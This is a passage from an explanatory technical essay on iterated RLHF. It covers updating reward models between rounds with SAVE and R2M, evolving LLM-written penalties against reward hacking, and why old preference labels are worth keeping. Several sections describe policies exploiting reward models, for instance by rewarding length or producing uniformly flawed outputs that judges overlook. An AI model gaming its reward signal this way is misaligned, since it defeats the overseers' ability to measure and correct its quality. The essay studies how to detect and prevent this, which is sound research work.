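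Small steps also give judges a chance to catch errors. Suppose a bad output makes up 1% of the policy's outputs and has the highest proxy score. After one round of best-of-2, it makes up 2%, so 1,000 random pairs from the new policy contain it about 40 times. Judges can then mark it as bad before the next round. If the developer went straight to best-of-1,024, nearly every output kept would be the bad one.

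### Updating the reward model without new labels

Human labels may arrive too slowly for a policy that changes with every training step, so two recent methods update the reward model between rounds using its own scores.

The method in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, called SAVE, gives the reward model a second output, V, which predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers. Those with a score R above V count as good and those below as bad, apart from answers within a margin that starts at about 1.1 points and shrinks to zero halfway through training. The reward model then minimises the sum of two losses:

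good answers: −average of log(e^R / (e^V + Σ e^R over all good answers))

bad answers: −log(e^V / (e^V + Σ e^R over all bad answers))

The first loss raises the scores of good answers above V, and the second lowers the scores of bad ones below it. V is trained separately, on the average score of all 16 answers.

A simpler method would label the highest-scoring answer as better than the lowest-scoring one, but this goes wrong when both are equally good. One prompt, for example, asks for the topic of a passage on early colour film. The answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" are both correct and score 7.47 and 7.72. Labelling the second as better would teach the reward model to prefer its wording. SAVE predicts an average score of 5.38 for this prompt, so both answers count as good. If they are the only good answers, the gradient of the first loss raises the lower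 score and slightly reduces the higher one.

The same property limits how well SAVE can train the reward model to tell high-tier answers apart. An excellent answer and a decent one can both score above V, and the loss then draws their scores together too. SAVE can also make the reward model's mistakes worse. In the antibiotics example, the best answer, A, scores below average, so training would push its score down further once the margin was small enough to include it.

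The gains are correspondingly small. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, SAVE raised average benchmark accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 for pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs and 0.4 for further training on existing labelled pairs. SAVE gained only 0.5 points when the policy was frozen, which supports the idea that a policy still being trained supplies more useful outputs. With a weaker policy, however, the difference between training and freezing it was only 0.3 points. A new policy trained against the improved reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for one trained against the original.

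The second method, R2M (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*), feeds the reward model the policy's last-layer activations for each answer and gradually increases their influence on the score. Training updates only the final scoring layer and the small network that reads these activations, which keeps compute low. The training pairs come from the reward model's own scores, with the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser.

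On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, whose prompts the policy also trained on, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. For a policy based on Llama-3-8B, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the scoring layer, without the activations, gave 31.0%, and replacing the activations with random noise gave 25.4%, so the activations seem to contain useful information about quality.

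However, R2M uses the pairing that SAVE avoids, and adds a loss term that sharpens the differences between scores in a group. Huang and colleagues argue that this is safe because the term has no effect when all scores are identical and random errors cancel out on average, but a consistent bias towards a certain style would not. The term also standardises scores within each group first, so it treats a group whose scores barely differ like one whose scores differ widely.

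A judge that doesn't rely on the reward model can catch errors that these methods would reinforce. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) describes a method in which a language model periodically reads the policy's outputs during training and writes penalties for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then applies the penalties to every output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this let training continue longer and improved results on external benchmarks. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviours already found, so a single round of corrections apparently wasn't enough. A developer could use such penalties to decide which outputs to send to human judges.

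### Keeping the old labels

Old labels on weak outputs are still useful after the policy stops producing those outputs, because a reward model trained only on newer labels may reward them again. Suppose new labels have removed I and J from the policy in the antibiotics example, and it now mostly produces B, D and E. In the next round, judges prefer B to D, B to E and D to E. The longer answer wins every time, so a reward model trained only on these labels could learn to reward length again, and J would return. If the training data also includes the old label "D beats J", rewarding length no longer fits every label, because J is longer than D, and the model has to learn a better rule.

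Such a label has little influence as long as the reward model ranks the pair correctly. If D scores three points above J, the loss gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of about 0.05. If retraining reverses the order and puts J three points ahead, the magnitude rises to about 0.95. Old labels therefore mainly keep retraining from reversing earlier rankings, and they interfere little with what the model learns from new labels.

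Labels from earlier rounds matter even more if each round restarts from the original policy, the approach Wolf and colleagues found most robust. The policy then produces weaker outputs again before it reaches the frontier, and the reward model must still rank them correctly. This may be why the equal-sized sample, about three quarters of which came from earlier rounds, did slightly better than the newest labels alone.

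Old labels also preserve variety. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, so each new round of labels may cover fewer kinds of answer. Bai and colleagues partly counteracted this by letting crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once, from different rounds and stages of training.

Keeping old labels uses none of the label budget, though retraining takes more computing time each round. The main reason to discard some is that the standard of judgement has changed. For example, the questions that Meta's annotators answered changed as new problems and features appeared. If judges' standards have shifted, relabelling a small sample of old pairs would show whether the old labels are still valid.

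A developer who keeps the labels from every round doesn't need to buy many new low-tier ones. Each round's best outputs become the next round's middle or low tier, so labeling the current policy's outputs gradually covers the whole range. The first round should probably still be fairly large, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Starting from a strong existing reward model could reduce the number of labels needed in that round.

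In later rounds, some labels should compare the new policy's outputs with those of earlier policies. A policy that has learned to exploit the reward model may produce outputs that all share the same flaw. Judges would hardly notice the flaw when comparing these outputs with one another, but could see it immediately when comparing one with a good answer from an earlier round.
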